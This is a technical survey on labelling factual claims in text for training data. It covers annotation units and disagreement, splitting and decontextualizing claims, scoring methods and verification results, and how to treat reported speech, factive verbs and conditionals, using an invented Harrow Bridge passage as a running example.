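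One claim that remained mixed was that the company Groupe La Québécoise had privately operated the "Aerobus", an airport shuttle in Montreal. The cited article confirmed that the shuttle belonged to La Québécoise, but workers found no support for the words "privately" and "Groupe". Across all partially supported claims, they marked about a quarter of the words as unsupported, so labelling each whole claim unsupported would have wrongly included the other three quarters.

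Labels on words are particularly useful for errors in otherwise accurate text. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found five errors, none of them a fabrication. Two of the errors gave the same threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and marking only "175" would show what to correct.

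Some errors can't be assigned to particular words. Suppose a sentence says that the Mill Bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1928 and the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. Changing either the name or the year would make the sentence true, so two careful annotators could mark different words. Annotation rules can settle such cases, for example by keeping the subject fixed, but the choice of rule is arbitrary.

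### Why annotators disagree about single claims

Small units do not guarantee agreement. In Kamoi and colleagues' data, agreement on claims was 0.62. In *AMBIFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree, using about 10,700 claims that crowd workers had written by rephrasing yes-or-no search-engine queries. At least five annotators judged each pairing of a claim with a Wikipedia passage, unless the first two both found no evidence either way. Agreement was 0.49 on whether a passage supported a claim, and 0.39 when annotators judged the passage's sentences one at a time.

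The annotators had often read the claim differently. One claim was "You cannot have a skunk as a pet", and according to the passage, keeping skunks is legal in Britain. Five of the seven annotators labelled the claim refuted, one supported and one neutral, presumably because the claim doesn't specify a country. In "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK", "can" might mean that shops accept the coins or that the law allows their use.

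Glockner and colleagues examined 384 such cases to see which features went with disagreement. The strongest links were with vague words, missing details such as the country, and evidence that made a claim likely without establishing it. Negation in the claim also reduced agreement. Together with a few other features, these explained about 37 per cent of the variation. Carelessness and chance could account for much of the rest.

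The annotators could often tell which cases were difficult. Agreement was only 0.21 on pairs that at least one of them had flagged as unclear, and 0.82 on the rest. The latter figure falls to 0.55 without the many passages that were clearly irrelevant to the claim.

Biographies have the same problem on a smaller scale. About 70 per cent of the disagreements that Min and colleagues examined concerned debatable claims, such as the claim that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. He is labelled an inventor in the title of his Wikipedia page, but he commercialised the metal detector without inventing it.

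Glockner and colleagues recommend keeping all the votes as a "soft label" instead of recording only the majority verdict. On the unclear pairs, a single verdict would match only 67 per cent of the votes. Models that had also trained on these pairs were better at predicting how people's votes would divide. For truth labels, however, vote shares are easy to misread as probabilities. The skunk claim is false in Britain and may be true elsewhere, so five votes out of seven against it do not make it 71 per cent likely to be false. It would be better to add the country to the claim and label the result.

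### The cost and reliability of claim labels

Labelling a biography in the FActScore study cost $4, or about 12 cents per claim. Kamoi and colleagues paid each worker $0.75 per sentence to label all its claims and mark the unsupported words, and used three to five workers per sentence. At that rate, a biography of eight sentences would cost $18 to $30.

Models are much cheaper. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, which compares search methods, used a model to split answers into several hundred claims and judge them for about $2, or roughly half a cent per claim. That is still too expensive for a whole training corpus, because labelling a trillion words as dense with claims as biographies written by ChatGPT would cost about a billion dollars. In addition, 10 to 14 per cent of the model's verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the same requests.

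A developer who needs only one verdict on a short answer may not need to split it into claims. Zhang had models check answers against a reference, either claim by claim or as a whole. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, checking by claim was right 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for judging the whole answer, and the two methods used a similar amount of text. For answers that were long lists, checking by claim used 42 to 61 per cent more text.

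A verifier that produces good average scores may still be unsuitable for labelling training data. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced the commercial models in FActScore with open ones. Across ten language models, the new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones but were much lower. GPT-4's score fell from 60 or 73 per cent, depending on the original verifier, to 50. This is harmless for ranking models, but if "supported" and "not supported" are stored as labels in a training set, the individual verdicts need to be right. Min and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with their own verifiers. The one that judged single claims best was too lenient, and a less accurate one often came closer to the human average because its mistakes cancelled out.

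Disagreement between verifiers can show where human checking would help most. In the cardiology study, experts found errors in 27 per cent of the accepted claims that a second model had disputed, but in only 2 per cent of a random sample of accepted claims.

### The Harrow Bridge passage by unit

The Harrow Bridge passage contains one error. The bridge carries 28,000 vehicles a day, not 40,000. Everything else is true if we label it by what the author means. The mayor did say what the author reports, for instance, and the sarcastic remark about decoration means that the rust is serious. The first sentence makes two claims, and we count each of the other sentences as one claim.

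| Unit | Result | Words labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | False | All 55 |
| Sentence | 5 of 6 true | 12 |
| Claim | 6 of 7 true | 5 ("carries 40,000 vehicles a day") |
| Marked words | One error | 1 ("40,000") |

A developer who deletes false paragraphs would lose all seven claims because one number is wrong. Deleting the false sentence would lose only one true claim, the opening date, and deleting the false claim would leave "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931." Deleting only the marked word would leave the ungrammatical "carries vehicles a day", so labels on words are more useful for correcting text than for filtering it.

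The scores for sentences and claims, 83 and 86 per cent, are close because only one sentence makes more than one claim. The two scores could differ much more in text like ChatGPT's biographies, which have more than four claims per sentence.

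## Splitting text into claims that stand alone

Labeling individual claims requires first splitting the text into them. The Harrow Bridge passage makes seven claims, but several are unclear on their own. "Carries 40,000 vehicles a day" lacks a subject, and "It has never been closed for repairs" doesn't name the bridge. Researchers call the splitting "decomposition", and they use "decontextualization" for rewriting each piece so that it stands alone. Either step can change the meaning, so a correct verdict on the resulting claim can be the wrong label for the original text.

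### Splitting a sentence and restoring names

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a system that splits sentences into claims and then repairs the claims. The paper's example is a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921. A language model splits it at "and", so the second claim begins "He received". A program then looks for claims that still contain two clauses, near-duplicates, and missing names, dates and numbers. The check for missing names doesn't flag "He", because it only requires "Albert Einstein" to appear in at least one claim. A separate check for claims that don't stand alone does flag it, and the program replaces "He" with the name.

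Repairs can also undo a split. When the program's rules don't fix every fault, the system prompts the language model to correct its own output. In one case, the model had correctly separated a vaccine's effect on symptoms from the number of volunteers in the trial, but the repair put the number back into the first claim as a relative clause. This happened in about 4 per cent of the examples in one test set.

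*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* puts the steps in a different order. The model receives the sentence, the two sentences on either side, and the question that the text answers. It first picks out the checkable part and rewrites it so that every reference is clear. It then identifies relations such as cause, time and comparison before splitting the rewritten text into claims.

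The step for relations matters because splitting can remove them. CREDENCE instructs the model to split "A because B" into A and B. "The bridge closed because its cables had corroded" would then become two claims that could both be true even if the bridge had closed for another reason. The claim about the cause would get no label.

### What "it" refers to

The sixth sentence of the Harrow Bridge passage, "It has never been closed for repairs", follows a sentence about Dana Reed's novel, so "it" could mean the real bridge or the one in the novel. The claim is true of the real bridge, but nobody can judge whether it is true of the fictional one without reading the novel.

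A model given only two sentences on either side would probably get this wrong. Its context would include the sarcastic remark about rust and the sentence about the novel, but not the first sentence, which is the only one that contains the name "Harrow Bridge". The model might write "The bridge in Dana Reed's novel has never been closed for repairs." Claimify's window of five sentences would include the name. Someone who reads the whole passage will most likely choose the real bridge, since the passage is about that bridge and mentions the novel only once.

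The procedure in *Distill and Align* lets the model answer that a sentence cannot be decontextualized, and then produces no claim. With the short window, that would be the right answer here. But it would discard a claim that most readers understand, so it makes sense to try a wider window first.

Restoring the name isn't enough, because "never" covers only the time up to the day of writing. If the bridge closes for repairs next spring, the stored claim "The Harrow Bridge has never been closed for repairs" will become false, even though the original sentence was true when it was written. The claim needs a date, which the passage doesn't give. A developer can often get the date of a web page or newspaper article from its publication record.

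### How much context to add

Methods differ in the context they restore. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares several of them. SAFE, which checks claims with Google searches, replaces pronouns and descriptions such as "the bridge". VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) mainly adds times and places, and does so while splitting the text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) and *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) add context in a separate step after the split. Both aim to distinguish people or things that share a name while adding as little as possible.

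Adding little is good advice, because each addition could be false. Suppose there are two Harrow Bridges, and a model distinguishes them by writing "The Harrow Bridge that carries 40,000 vehicles a day has never been closed for repairs." The author's claim about repairs is true, but the rewritten version includes the wrong traffic figure from the first sentence. A strict verifier would reject it, and the author's original sentence about repairs would be labeled false even though it contains no error. The name of the town would have been a safer addition. If a longer description is unavoidable, the verifier has to be told which part of the claim to check.

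Adding too little context also causes errors. If the rewritten claim names no town, a verifier may find an article about the other Harrow Bridge and judge the claim against that article.

### Triples, sentences and qualifiers

Liu and colleagues compare three ways of writing claims, using a short text about France. According to the text, France is in Europe and, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people "excluding overseas departments".

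RefChecker, a method from 2024, writes every claim as a triple of subject, relation and object. It splits the population sentence into three triples. The first gives France a population of 64.5 million, the second dates that figure to 2026, and the third excludes the overseas departments. On its own, the first triple lacks both conditions, so a source that counts the overseas departments would contradict it.

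VeriScore keeps the population sentence whole, including its year and its exclusion. A verifier can understand it, but a wrong year makes the entire claim false.

TriQua attaches the conditions to a triple as qualifiers. The triple gives France's population as 64.5 million, one qualifier gives the year, and another gives the exclusion. Qualifiers may modify only the triple, not each other. The verifier receives the triple and its qualifiers together. If the evidence doesn't support the whole, it marks which part is wrong.

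For scoring, the triple counts as one unit and each qualifier as another, so a triple with m qualifiers makes m + 1 units. The score is

TriQuaScore = supported units / all units

after removing repeats. Repeats arise because two claims can share a condition. From a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies at the club Corinthians, TriQua may extract one claim per trophy, each with the qualifier that he played for Corinthians. That makes four units but only three pieces of information, so the shared qualifier counts once.

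Suppose the text about France gave the wrong year and got everything else right. The three forms would then score it as follows.

| Form | Units in the text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare triples | 4 | 3/4, if the verifier accepts the bare population figure |
| Full sentences | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triples with qualifiers | 4 | 3/4 |

TriQua's scoring is less convincing when the main fact is wrong. If the text gave France 94 million people, with the right year and the right exclusion, the verifier would mark only the population as wrong, and the text would again score 3/4. But the year specifies when France had that population, and France never had it, so the year can't be correct on its own. For a training label, it would be better to give the qualifiers of a false triple no verdict.

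Liu and colleagues tested TriQua's score on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that people had labelled for the FActScore study. When run with five open models, TriQua's scores had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.91 with the human ones, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for VeriScore and 0.86 to 0.90 for RefChecker. With three of the five models, RefChecker's plain triples ranked the biographies slightly better than TriQua did. TriQua's scores were the closest to the human ones, differing by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for VeriScore.

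These differences are small, and the test slightly favours TriQua because the human scores count small facts, so a method that also counts small units should come closer to them. When Liu and colleagues scored each triple and its qualifiers as a single claim, the gap rose to between 9 and 10 points. The correlations also compare totals for whole biographies, so they don't show how often TriQua correctly identifies which part of a claim is false.

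The three forms differ more clearly on harder text. Liu and colleagues split 200 longer GPT-4 answers on subjects such as business and virology, and had two models judge the results. The text didn't support 7 to 9 per cent of RefChecker's triples, 3 to 4 per cent of VeriScore's sentences, and about 2 per cent of TriQua's claims. RefChecker also extracted about half as many claims as the other two. VeriScore's sentences were the most likely to stand alone, at 97 to 98 per cent, but some did so by adding information that wasn't in the text.

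### Checking the claims against the text

A finished set of claims should be tested for additions and omissions. The splitter has added something if the text doesn't support every claim, and has left something out if the claims together don't support the text. According to Liu and colleagues, Metropolitansky and Larson apply both tests to Claimify's output and also test whether each claim stands alone. The test for omissions should cover only checkable content, since Claimify removes the rest on purpose.

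Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, turns similar tests into numbers. "Correctness" is the share of claims that follow from the text. "Completeness" is the probability, as estimated by a model, that the combined claims and the original say the same. A third measure penalises repetition. It puts claims into one group if either follows from the other, and computes

−Σ<sub>C</sub> P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. A splitter that returns the text unchanged does well on the first two measures but gets zero on the third, because there is only one group. If n claims are all distinct, the third measure equals log n. It therefore keeps rising as the list gets longer, and cannot tell a splitter when to stop.

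Huang uses "correct" to mean faithful to the text, including its mistakes. In one of Huang's examples, a text gives the wrong birth date for a man named Lanny Flaherty. A model that has learned the right date may put it in the claim without being asked, and the verifier will then find the claim supported. In a training set, the original sentence would then be labeled "true" despite its false date. The same would happen if a splitter changed the Harrow Bridge's 40,000 vehicles to 28,000. Models that have learned more facts have more opportunities to make this mistake, so it is worth comparing every number and date in the claims with the original text.

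Simple omissions are also common in some kinds of text. Tran and colleagues measured what share of a sentence's names, dates and numbers remained after splitting. On Wikipedia sentences, all four of their models kept more than 99 per cent. On news text, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, kept 83 per cent and Gemini Flash kept 84. The full set of checks and repairs raised Qwen3-8B only to 88 per cent, but raised Gemini Flash to almost 100. Losing one number can be serious, as when a splitter using FActScore's instructions dropped the "1,000" from "1,000 years" in a sentence about climate.

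Other splitters produce too many claims. *Distill and Align* reports that people who examined the claims found that FActScore's instructions covered the text well but produced many overlapping or trivial claims, such as the claim that "12 Feb. 2025" is a date. Training on these would teach a model many useless facts, and the share of claims labeled "true" would overstate the text's accuracy.

### Whether splitting improves verdicts

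Neither splitting claims nor rewriting them to stand alone made a verifier much more accurate in an early experiment. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) assembled ten datasets of claims paired with documents. Splitting the claims improved GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and raised the cost of the test from $107 to $212. Rewriting them to stand alone raised the cost to $161 and didn't improve accuracy, probably because each claim came with a document on the same subject, which made most references in the claims easy to guess.

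Liu and colleagues found much the same with models newer than GPT-4 on ClearFacts, a set of short, difficult claims that also come with evidence. Judging each claim whole gave the best results overall. TriQua came second, and almost matched whole-claim judging when using the larger of two Qwen3.5 models.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested when splitting helps. They split 399 complex claims from PHEMEPlus, a collection of tweets about breaking news, into 1,169 subclaims. People labelled each subclaim true, false or unverified, and selected the evidence for it. Qwen3-14B then judged the whole claims. It did clearly better than without splitting when each subclaim came with its own evidence and the human verdict. When the subclaims came with their verdicts but all had the same full set of evidence, the improvement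 was too small to distinguish from chance.

This gain depended on the human verdicts. With the selected evidence but no verdicts, the model's F1 was lower than for unsplit claims, though its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false claims) was slightly higher. A model told which parts of a claim are true has much less to work out, so the gain with verdicts is best read as an upper limit on what splitting could achieve. On MMM-Fact, a large set of fact-checked claims, the model received no human verdicts or selected passages, only the subclaims with the same evidence repeated, and its score fell by almost 7 points.

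Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, studied claims about numbers and dates from the QuanTemp dataset. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each claim ten times, and either a majority vote or a second model trained to select the best reasoning decided the verdict. Splitting the claims into yes-or-no questions made little difference with the vote and made results slightly worse with the second model. The harm was mostly to claims with conflicting evidence. Some of the questions were about side issues and distracted the model from the disputed fact.

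Tran and colleagues report the largest benefits. Their splitter improved accuracy on all five datasets they tried when the verifier was a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. The gain was negligible on FEVER, where most claims already state a single fact, and very large on SciFact, which contains scientific claims.

| Test | Verifier | Whole claims | Split claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets in *MiniCheck* | GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 |
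| ClearFacts | Qwen3.5-397B | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| ClearFacts | Qwen3.5-122B | 87.6 | 83.5 |
| PHEMEPlus, own evidence and human verdicts | Qwen3-14B | 56.4 | 62.7 |
| PHEMEPlus, own evidence only | Qwen3-14B | 56.4 | 54.9 |
| MMM-Fact, shared evidence only | Qwen3-14B | 75.5 | 68.8 |
| QuanTemp, majority vote | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| QuanTemp, trained selector | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 89.8 | 90.0 |
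| SciFact | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 54.1 | 79.9 |

The first row gives balanced accuracy, the last two give plain accuracy, and the others give F1, so scores are comparable only within a row.

### Why the results differ

The length of the claims explains part of the pattern. Splitting cannot help with a claim that has only one part, and it can introduce errors. The MMM-Fact claims yielded about two subclaims each, compared with three for PHEMEPlus, so there was less to gain from splitting them.

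Retrieval is a stronger reason to split text, because a search for a long sentence may return pages about only its most prominent part, while a separate search for each claim can find evidence for all of them. The datasets in *MiniCheck* and ClearFacts supply the evidence, so they cannot show this benefit, but Tang and colleagues note that splitting may still be necessary for finding documents. *Distill and Align* offers some evidence for this. On long answers from Microsoft's chatbot, a method that made fewer than two subclaims per answer recognised 8 per cent of the unsupported answers, while one that made about 31 recognised 50 per cent. However, the second method also rejected many more of the supported answers, and its balanced accuracy was only 56 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

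Verifiers also differ in the size of claim they handle best. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) found that splitting helps weak verifiers more than strong ones, as Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*. A strong verifier can already handle several facts at once, so the splitter's mistakes may outweigh any benefit. But strength doesn't fully explain the differences, since the effect on the small specialised verifiers in *MiniCheck* ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2.

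Lu and colleagues varied the number of facts per claim and measured each verifier's confidence, meaning the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". One verifier based on Llama 3 was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four. They then trained a program to keep splitting claims as long as this raised the verifier's confidence. On claims of two or four facts from Perplexity AI's biographies, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ChatGPT's biographies, confidence rose but accuracy did not. For claims with four facts, checked with retrieved evidence, the trained program was the least accurate of the five methods compared. A developer should therefore choose the size of claims by testing accuracy on labelled examples rather than by relying on the verifier's confidence.

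The remaining factor is the rule for combining verdicts. Most of these studies call a sentence true only if the verifier accepts every subclaim. Suppose a verifier judges each subclaim correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A true sentence with four subclaims then passes 81 per cent of the time. If one of the four is false, the verifier rejects the sentence 96 per cent of the time. Splitting under this rule therefore finds more errors but raises more false alarms. With 23 subclaims, a wholly true text would pass only 31 per cent of the time.

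This may be one reason excessive splitting does badly. In *Distill and Align*, FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 subclaims per text and an F1 of 65.5, while the trained splitter produced 8.1 and scored 71.8. VeriScore's instructions, given to the same small model without special training, produced 8.3 and scored 69.8, so most of the improvement coincided with the drop in the number of subclaims. The main comparison has no score for unsplit text, so it doesn't show whether splitting a text into eight subclaims was better than not splitting it.

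A majority vote has the opposite fault, because it lets true parts outvote a false one. *CREDENCE* mentions both rules in different places. Its main example is a SciFact claim that a gene variant has two effects on proteins and causes certain neurons to degenerate. The evidence supports both protein effects but refutes the effect on neurons. The verifier wrongly passed the whole claim, but it refuted the part about neurons after the claim was split. The claim would still have passed a majority vote by two to one, so the example works only under the strict rule.

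The strict rule also makes the SciFact result hard to interpret. The test contains 124 refuted claims and 64 supported ones, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 66 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for unsplit claims. Some of the gain could come from refuting more often, but not all of it, because the final score was 80 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the claims join separate assertions with a conjunction, so splitting them seems unlikely to explain a gain of 26 points. The test would be fairer if it had separate scores for supported and refuted claims.

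The quality of the splitter also makes a large difference. Tran and colleagues tested the same verifier on CovidFact, a set of claims about COVID-19. Accuracy was 69 per cent without splitting, 49 per cent with FActScore's splitting instructions, and 71 per cent with their own splitter.

### Locating the error

These experiments all test whether splitting gives a better verdict on the original claim. Developers need that verdict to filter out false sentences, but to label or penalise particular claims, they need to know where the error is. Splitting could help them find it even if it never improved the verdict on a whole sentence.

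*MiniCheck* gives the example of a sentence summarizing a broadcast, which says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the transcript, the expert rejects the labour excuse but accepts the weather one. A good verifier can reject the sentence as a whole, but it can show which part is wrong only after the sentence is split into four claims. The transcript supports three of them, and the error is the claim that experts disagree about the weather.

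Labelling each claim separately also avoids having to combine verdicts for a whole sentence, so false alarms don't accumulate as they do under the strict rule. If a verifier is right about 95 per cent of claims, 95 per cent of the labels are right, however many claims each sentence contains.

The main concern is then the accuracy of the individual verdicts, which few of the studies report. Akhter and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, judging subclaims from PHEMEPlus using all the evidence for the original claim, identified only 31 per cent of the false ones. Only 28 per cent of the subclaims it called false were false. The task was unusually hard because the claims were rumours from breaking news, the evidence came from within two days of the event, and few subclaims were false. Still, a developer who deleted every claim this verifier called false would mostly delete ones that people had labelled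 true or unverified.

Judging each sentence whole and splitting only those that fail can reduce the number of checks. A true sentence implies only true claims, so the claims in a sentence that passes need no separate checks. With 4.4 claims per sentence, as in ChatGPT's biographies, and half of the sentences passing, this would take an average of 3.2 checks per sentence instead of 4.4. However, a verifier may pass a sentence in which several true claims obscure a false one, as happened with the claim about neurons. Splitting a random sample of the sentences that pass would show how often this occurs.

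## Quotations, reported speech and hypotheticals

A splitter that cuts "Mayor Ellis said last week that it is perfectly safe" down to its smallest part produces "The Harrow Bridge is perfectly safe." That claim is false, but the writer only reported that Ellis made it, so it is an embedded claim. Words in the same sentence, such as "said that", "if", "might" or "denied", usually show that a claim is embedded. These words are the claim's frame.

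### Two labels for one sentence

A sentence that reports speech can carry two labels. "Mayor Ellis said last week that the bridge is safe" is true as a report, because Ellis did say it, but the claim it reports is false, because inspectors rated the bridge unsafe. A recording of Ellis could confirm the report, but checking the claim requires evidence about the bridge.

A developer can keep both labels by storing two linked entries. The first is the whole claim with its frame, labelled by whether Ellis made the statement. The second is the content alone, labelled by whether it is true of the bridge, with a note of who put it forward and whether the text's author also backs it. Only claims the author backs should count for or against the text.

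Direct quotation needs a stricter test than reported speech. "Ellis said that the bridge is perfectly safe" is true if Ellis said something to that effect. If the author puts "perfectly safe" in quotation marks, the report is true only if Ellis used those words.

### What the verb tells the reader

Whether the author backs the content depends partly on the verb. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that a speaker who asks the question in their paper's title, *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?*, seems to believe that Florence is packed, while one who asks "Do you think that Florence is packed with visitors?" does not.

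The table applies four verbs to the claim that the Harrow Bridge's cables are sound, which is false.

| Sentence | What the author suggests about the cables | Can the sentence be true, given the corrosion? |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor knows that the cables are sound | They are sound | No |
| The mayor claims that the cables are sound | Nothing | Yes |
| The mayor denies that the cables are sound | Nothing | Yes |
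| The mayor pretends that the cables are sound | They are not sound | Yes |

The entry for the content should record the speaker's view of it as well as the speaker's name, because a speaker may be denying the content. If the cables are unsound, the content "the cables are sound" gets the label "false", but a mayor who denies it is right.

Linguists call verbs like "know" and "realise" factive. A writer who uses one is committed to the truth of the clause that follows it, and usually remains committed when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. Someone who writes "The mayor doesn't know that the cables are corroded" still implies that they are corroded. The same can be true after "if", as in "If the mayor knows that the cables are corroded, she should close the bridge." A labeller therefore cannot treat everything after "if" as unasserted.

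### FactBank: who is certain of what

*From structure to interpretation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2008) describes FactBank, a collection of 208 documents in which annotators labelled 8,837 events. An event here is anything a text presents as happening, not happening or being the case. Each event has a separate label for each relevant source, meaning the author and anyone whose view the author reports.

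Six of the eight main labels combine a degree of certainty (certain, probable or possible) with a direction (the event happened or it did not). The seventh is for a source who knows whether the event happened when the reader can't tell from the text, as in "John knows whether Mary came." The eighth is for a source who does not know or takes no position.

One sentence can need several of these labels. An example is "Izvestiya said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK in Russia's economy." The claim that everything was OK is certain according to the leaders, certainly false according to *Izvestiya*, a Russian newspaper, and left open by the author. None of these is a truth label, because only evidence about the Russian economy can show who was right. A developer who stored this claim would give it one truth label and a list of the three views.

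Annotators distinguished degrees of certainty by testing how a sentence could continue. "It may not change for a couple of years" can continue with "but it most probably will", so "may not" expresses only a possibility. Adding "but it probably will" to "I think it's not going to change" sounds contradictory, so that sentence expresses a probability.

Frames also combine, so a list of verbs can't always determine whether a sentence presents an event as real. Saurí and Pustejovsky give three versions of a sentence about fire inspections of the British royal family's private quarters. The inspections take place if the family "will continue to allow" them, do not take place if it "will continue to refuse to allow" them, and may or may not take place if it "may refuse to allow" them.

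Agreement was high, at 0.88 for finding the words that introduce a new source, 0.95 for identifying the source, and 0.82 for choosing the label. However, adjudicators corrected the results of each step before annotators began the next, so mistakes could not build up as they would in an automatic system. About two thirds of a sample of the disagreements over labels were real ambiguities. In one ambiguous sentence, authorities wanted to question a woman who had allegedly travelled with a suspect, "according to an investigator". The investigator may be the source for the whole sentence or only for the journey.

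### CommitmentBank: how ordinary readers judge

FactBank's annotators were linguistics students applying detailed tests, but *The CommitmentBank* (De Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) used untrained readers. Its 1,200 short passages come from newspapers, fiction and conversations, and each ends with a sentence in which one of 48 verbs introduces a clause. The verb is negated or appears in a question, after "if" or with a word such as "might". At least eight people rated how certain the speaker of each passage is about the clause, from −3 (certain that it is false) to +3 (certain that it is true).

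In about two thirds of the 982 passages analysed, raters disagreed on whether the speaker was committed to the content. One dissenter is enough to count as disagreement, so this proportion can be high even when most raters agree. If each of eight raters had a one-in-eight chance of departing from the usual answer, they would disagree on about 66 per cent of passages. These passages are also harder than average, since each contains a word that could cancel the speaker's commitment.

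Factive verbs got higher ratings, but whether a verb was factive explained little. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, factivity scored 0.126, the person of the verb's subject ("I", "you" or somebody else) scored 0.124, and the particular verb scored 0.228. The verb's subject matters because "If he discovers that the data has been falsified" suggests that it has been, while "If I discover" leaves open whether it has.

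Even for "know", ratings varied from passage to passage. All the raters gave +3 to "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds", but "How do you know the baby was born here?" averaged −0.25. When a speaker said "I don't know uh that I would ever want a cat", every rater thought that the speaker did not want one. A program that treated "know" as always factive would extract the opposite. "Pretend" had one of the five lowest average ratings, though only four of the passages used it.

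Some embedded clauses cannot be turned into standalone claims. One passage describes a ruling on drug makers "that could prove Mindy Hymowitz's mother didn't use their pill". "Their" refers to whichever company might prove it, so the clause contains no specific claim that could be extracted and checked. De Marneffe and colleagues discarded such passages, others that were hard to paraphrase, and errors made by their software. In total, they discarded 40 to 70 per cent of what the software found, depending on the type of text. A labelling project should expect to leave some embedded clauses without a label of their own.

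### How well language models do this

In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) tested seven language models on FactBank without training them for the task. Results improved when a smaller, specially trained model first identified the events. The best F1 for the author's views was 78.9 per cent, from OpenAI's o1, but the best for the views of other people mentioned in the text was only 25.3 per cent, from DeepSeek R1.

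The lower score exaggerates the weakness, because an answer counted only if the source, the event and the label all matched FactBank's. Murzaku and Rambow classified 326 errors R1 made about other people's views. In 150 of them, R1 missed an event or added one, and FactBank's definition of an event is complicated. Only 53 were wrong labels, such as treating "Mary offered to buy an apple" as evidence that she bought or probably would buy one. The other 123 concerned the source, and R1 often named the author instead of the person quoted. This is the worst mistake for truth labels, because it treats a reported claim as the author's own assertion. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better.

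*Assertion and Belief* (2026) asked models what a speaker might say in different situations. Most models treated her as someone who asserts only what she believes but can say things she doesn't believe when reading aloud, which is not asserting. They seem to distinguish saying a sentence from asserting it, at least when the situation is described to them.

Language models have more trouble with content that a sentence presupposes. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tested models on Japanese words that work like "also" and "only". For example, "Ken also came" presupposes that somebody else came. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score, 0.85, but scored 0.42 on problems that depended on presuppositions. English verbs like "know" may be easier, but they require the same kind of inference.

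The frame around a claim can also distort a model's verdict on it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models with questions that presupposed claims to different degrees. Between the most neutral questions and those with the strongest presuppositions, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B without reasoning fell from 59.5 to 44.9 per cent, while that of Qwen 3 32B with reasoning fell only from 72.2 to 69.0. GPT-OSS at its medium reasoning setting still dropped from 70.6 to 54.5, so reasoning isn't a complete remedy. A developer who wants a verdict on the content is safer giving the verifier the plain claim than a question that assumes it.

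### "If" and "might"

"If the cables failed, the deck would fall within seconds" involves three claims to label: that the cables have failed, that the deck has fallen, and that the first would cause the second within seconds. The first two are false, but the third is true according to the inspectors' engineering model.

"If the cables fail, the deck will fall" is false if the cables fail and the deck stays up. Counterfactuals are harder to judge, since they say what would happen, or would have happened, in a situation that isn't actual. The simplest rule in logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. If the cables haven't failed, that rule would make "If the cables failed, the deck would float" just as true as "If the cables failed, the deck would fall."

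Philosophers have looked for a better rule but haven't agreed on one. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis both proposed that "If A had happened, B would have happened" is true if, among the possible situations where A happens, B happens in those most like the real one. Suppose nobody tossed a fair coin, and someone says, "If you had tossed it, it would have landed heads." Situations with heads and with tails seem equally close to the real one. The sentence is then false on Lewis's theory and neither true nor false on Stalnaker's. Dorothy Edgington argues that conditionals don't have truth values. On her view, people assess them by how probable B is if we suppose A, which for the coin is one half.

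An annotator doesn't have to choose between these theories. They lead to similar labels when a well-tested model makes B nearly certain given A, as with the bridge. The annotator can label that conditional "supported" and name the engineering model as the source, or rewrite it as a report, "The inspectors' model predicts that the deck would fall within seconds of the cables failing", which is true or false under any of the theories. The coin sentence is better left "not assessed", perhaps with the probability recorded. "If Ellis had lost the election, the bridge would be closed" is also better left "not assessed", because nobody has a reliable model for it. The conditional's label doesn't carry over to its two halves, which need to be labeled separately or left unlabeled.

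Claims with "might" are also hard to label. To refute "The cables might fail this year", a labeller would need evidence, already available when the author wrote, that failure was impossible. A year without a failure is not enough. The labeller therefore needs the date of the text and has to judge what people could have known then. If a splitter drops "might", the sentence becomes a prediction that the cables will fail, which a year without a failure does refute.

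### When the frame gets lost

Splitters can keep most frames if developers tell them to. Tran and colleagues told their splitter to preserve reporting verbs and never turn a reported intention into an event. One automatic check found that 95 to 97 per cent of such frames survived, and another found 98 to 99 per cent. The stricter check looks for 27 words, such as "said", "denied" and "alleged", but not "tweeted" or "posted", so it may miss losses in social media text. Even at these rates, splitting a corpus with a million reported claims would make between 10,000 and 50,000 of them appear to be the author's own.

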